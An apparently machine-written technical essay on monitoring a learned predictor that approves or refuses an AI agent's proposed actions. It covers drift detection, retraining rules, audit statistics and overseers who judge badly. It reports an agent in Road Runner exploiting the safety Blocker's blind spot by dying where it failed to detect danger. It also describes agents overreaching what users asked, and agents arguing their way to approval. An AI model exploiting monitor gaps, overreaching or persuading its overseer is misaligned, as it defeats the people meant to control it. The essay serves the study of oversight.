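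The weight given to handing cases over is the weak point in applying this result to an overseer. Handing over is weighted at 0.3 units, the same as six labels, but 100 returned decisions take as much of a person's time as 100 audits.

An upper bound on the error rate is still useful for deciding when the predictor can take over again. If a retrained predictor is wrong on 10% of its audits, a simple 95% bound from Hoeffding's inequality falls below 20% only after about 150 audits, or three days at 50 a day. A bound that remains valid however often the overseer checks it would require more audits.

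*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious procedure. It retrains a model only if a detector has fired, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the old model running. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, and the procedure restores the old model if the new one does worse.

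This procedure did not match or beat simpler ones everywhere, although they had expected it to. When the penalty for retraining was no more than the penalty for one wrong prediction, retraining at every opportunity or after every alarm did best on all 13 streams, apart from ties. Removing the trial period improved the results on 11 streams. The procedure beat retraining on a schedule, retraining after every alarm and doing nothing on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was high. On a real forest-cover dataset, for example, it had to be 146 to 1,706 times the penalty for a wrong prediction. The evidence for returning to the old model was also poor. In the test designed for it, which used subtly corrupted data, the procedure did worse than both kinds of retraining.

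Retraining on an overseer's decisions takes a lot of labeling time, though. The training window holds 2,700 cases, so the 70% rule requires 1,890 labels, which take more than 31 hours at one minute each. If a wrong approval takes ten minutes to repair, that is as much time as repairing 189 of them, which is within the range where caution was worthwhile on three of the four streams. Ordinary audits would need 95 days to supply the labels. Adding the 100 returned decisions a day shortens this to about 16 days, but those decisions cover only actions that are hard to undo, so the new predictor would learn less about other actions.

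A new approval predictor can also be tested without making live decisions. The old and new predictors can both answer the same audited cases, and the overseer can count only the cases where exactly one of them is right. Sadeghian and colleagues put these counts into the same formula as above and require *z* to be at least 1. If only the new predictor is right in 14 of 100 cases and only the old one in 6, *z* is 1.8 and the new one takes over. If the counts are 10 and 8, *z* is 0.5 and the old one stays. Since a *z* of at least 1 would arise by chance about one time in six, an overseer might want a higher threshold for approvals of payments or deletions.

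### Errors that cancel out

A constant error rate can hide a change. If an overseer becomes stricter, the predictor may make 20 more wrong approvals a day and 20 fewer wrong refusals, which leaves the total at 100. The separate streams show this change, although the rise in wrong approvals from 10% to 12.5% would take months to detect. Changes can also offset each other within one stream, for example if the predictor gets worse on purchases and better on deletions.

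Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, address this by grouping similar cases and running ADWIN on each group. When a group's detector fires, they retrain the model for that group alone. This reduced retraining effort by up to 75% and kept accuracy competitive, although regularly retraining on a sliding window of recent cases was often more accurate. They created the drift by altering ordinary datasets group by group, and a real overseer's change of mind may not follow group boundaries.

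Grouping actions by their consequences seems a sensible start, since people often have different standards for different consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used four groups: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In a related test with a more detailed list of actions, a language model's choice of main action matched that of human reviewers for 90 out of 100 unfamiliar software tools.

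With four groups in each of the two streams, there are eight detectors. At 20 audits a day, if the error rate monitored by one detector doubled, the change would take 42 days to detect. Asking the overseer about past cases again can be quicker, because the overseer can answer 100 in under two hours and look at each group separately. But with 25 cases in a group, only a large change would be detectable.

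### Rare and grave errors

Suppose one in 1,000 predicted approvals, or 0.8 a day, would cause serious damage. An overseer who audits 10 predicted approvals a day would find one every 100 days on average, and about 80 would have taken effect by then. If the overseer found no such case in a year of audits, 3,650 in all, the true rate could still be about 0.08%, or 240 serious mistakes a year.

Training a predictor to recognise rare dangers is also slow. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time it requires as

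time per label × cases per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed

In the game Pong, the time needed to collect 120 examples of catastrophes came to about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per case and one catastrophe in every 166 cases. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they made up only about one case in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

An agent can also find the predictor's mistakes and exploit them. An early version of the Blocker in Road Runner worked well for 16 million frames. The agent then learned that it could earn more points by dying in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to its level without any oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A long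 run of good results is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will keep working while the agent is still learning.

More random audits would help only slowly, so dangerous actions need another protection. An overseer can personally decide the few most dangerous proposals, whatever the predictor's answer. Some actions can be off limits altogether. For example, Anthropic's classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode.

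The overseer can also plant dangerous proposals that never run and see whether the predictor refuses them. Fifty refusals out of fifty would suggest a miss rate below about 6% for dangers of that kind, but would give little evidence about dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

### An overseer who judges badly

The error stream measures agreement with the overseer, so it records a 0 when the predictor and the overseer both approve something harmful. Yan's experiment suggests that this could be common. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". In this group, 148 of the overreaching actions went ahead, and people had personally approved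 133 of them. A predictor trained on these decisions could reach a very low error rate by approving the same actions.

Some of those approvals may have been sincere. The researcher decided which actions counted as overreach, and a participant may have welcomed an extra step the agent took. The participants also had nothing real at stake.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor overseeing an agent may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never act that way. Their agent therefore asks the mentor to choose an action, which is safer than asking for approval but takes more work. Reviewing a whole plan is a compromise that takes less work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap may be partly because plans are more open to improvement, but it suggests that people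 read them.

An agent's explanation can also mislead the overseer. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't argue for approval. In audits, an overseer could likewise decide from the user's request and the action alone, and read the explanation only afterwards.

The two error streams give some warning of carelessness. If a frozen predictor learned from careful decisions and the overseer later starts to approve almost everything, wrong refusals will rise and wrong approvals will fall. Planted proposals can help distinguish this from a deliberate relaxation of standards, since an overseer who has only become more lenient should still refuse a proposal to delete a production database. A second person can independently decide some of the same cases. The overseer should not retrain the predictor until the cause is clear, because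 the predictor would learn any careless decisions as the new standard and the error rate would return to normal.
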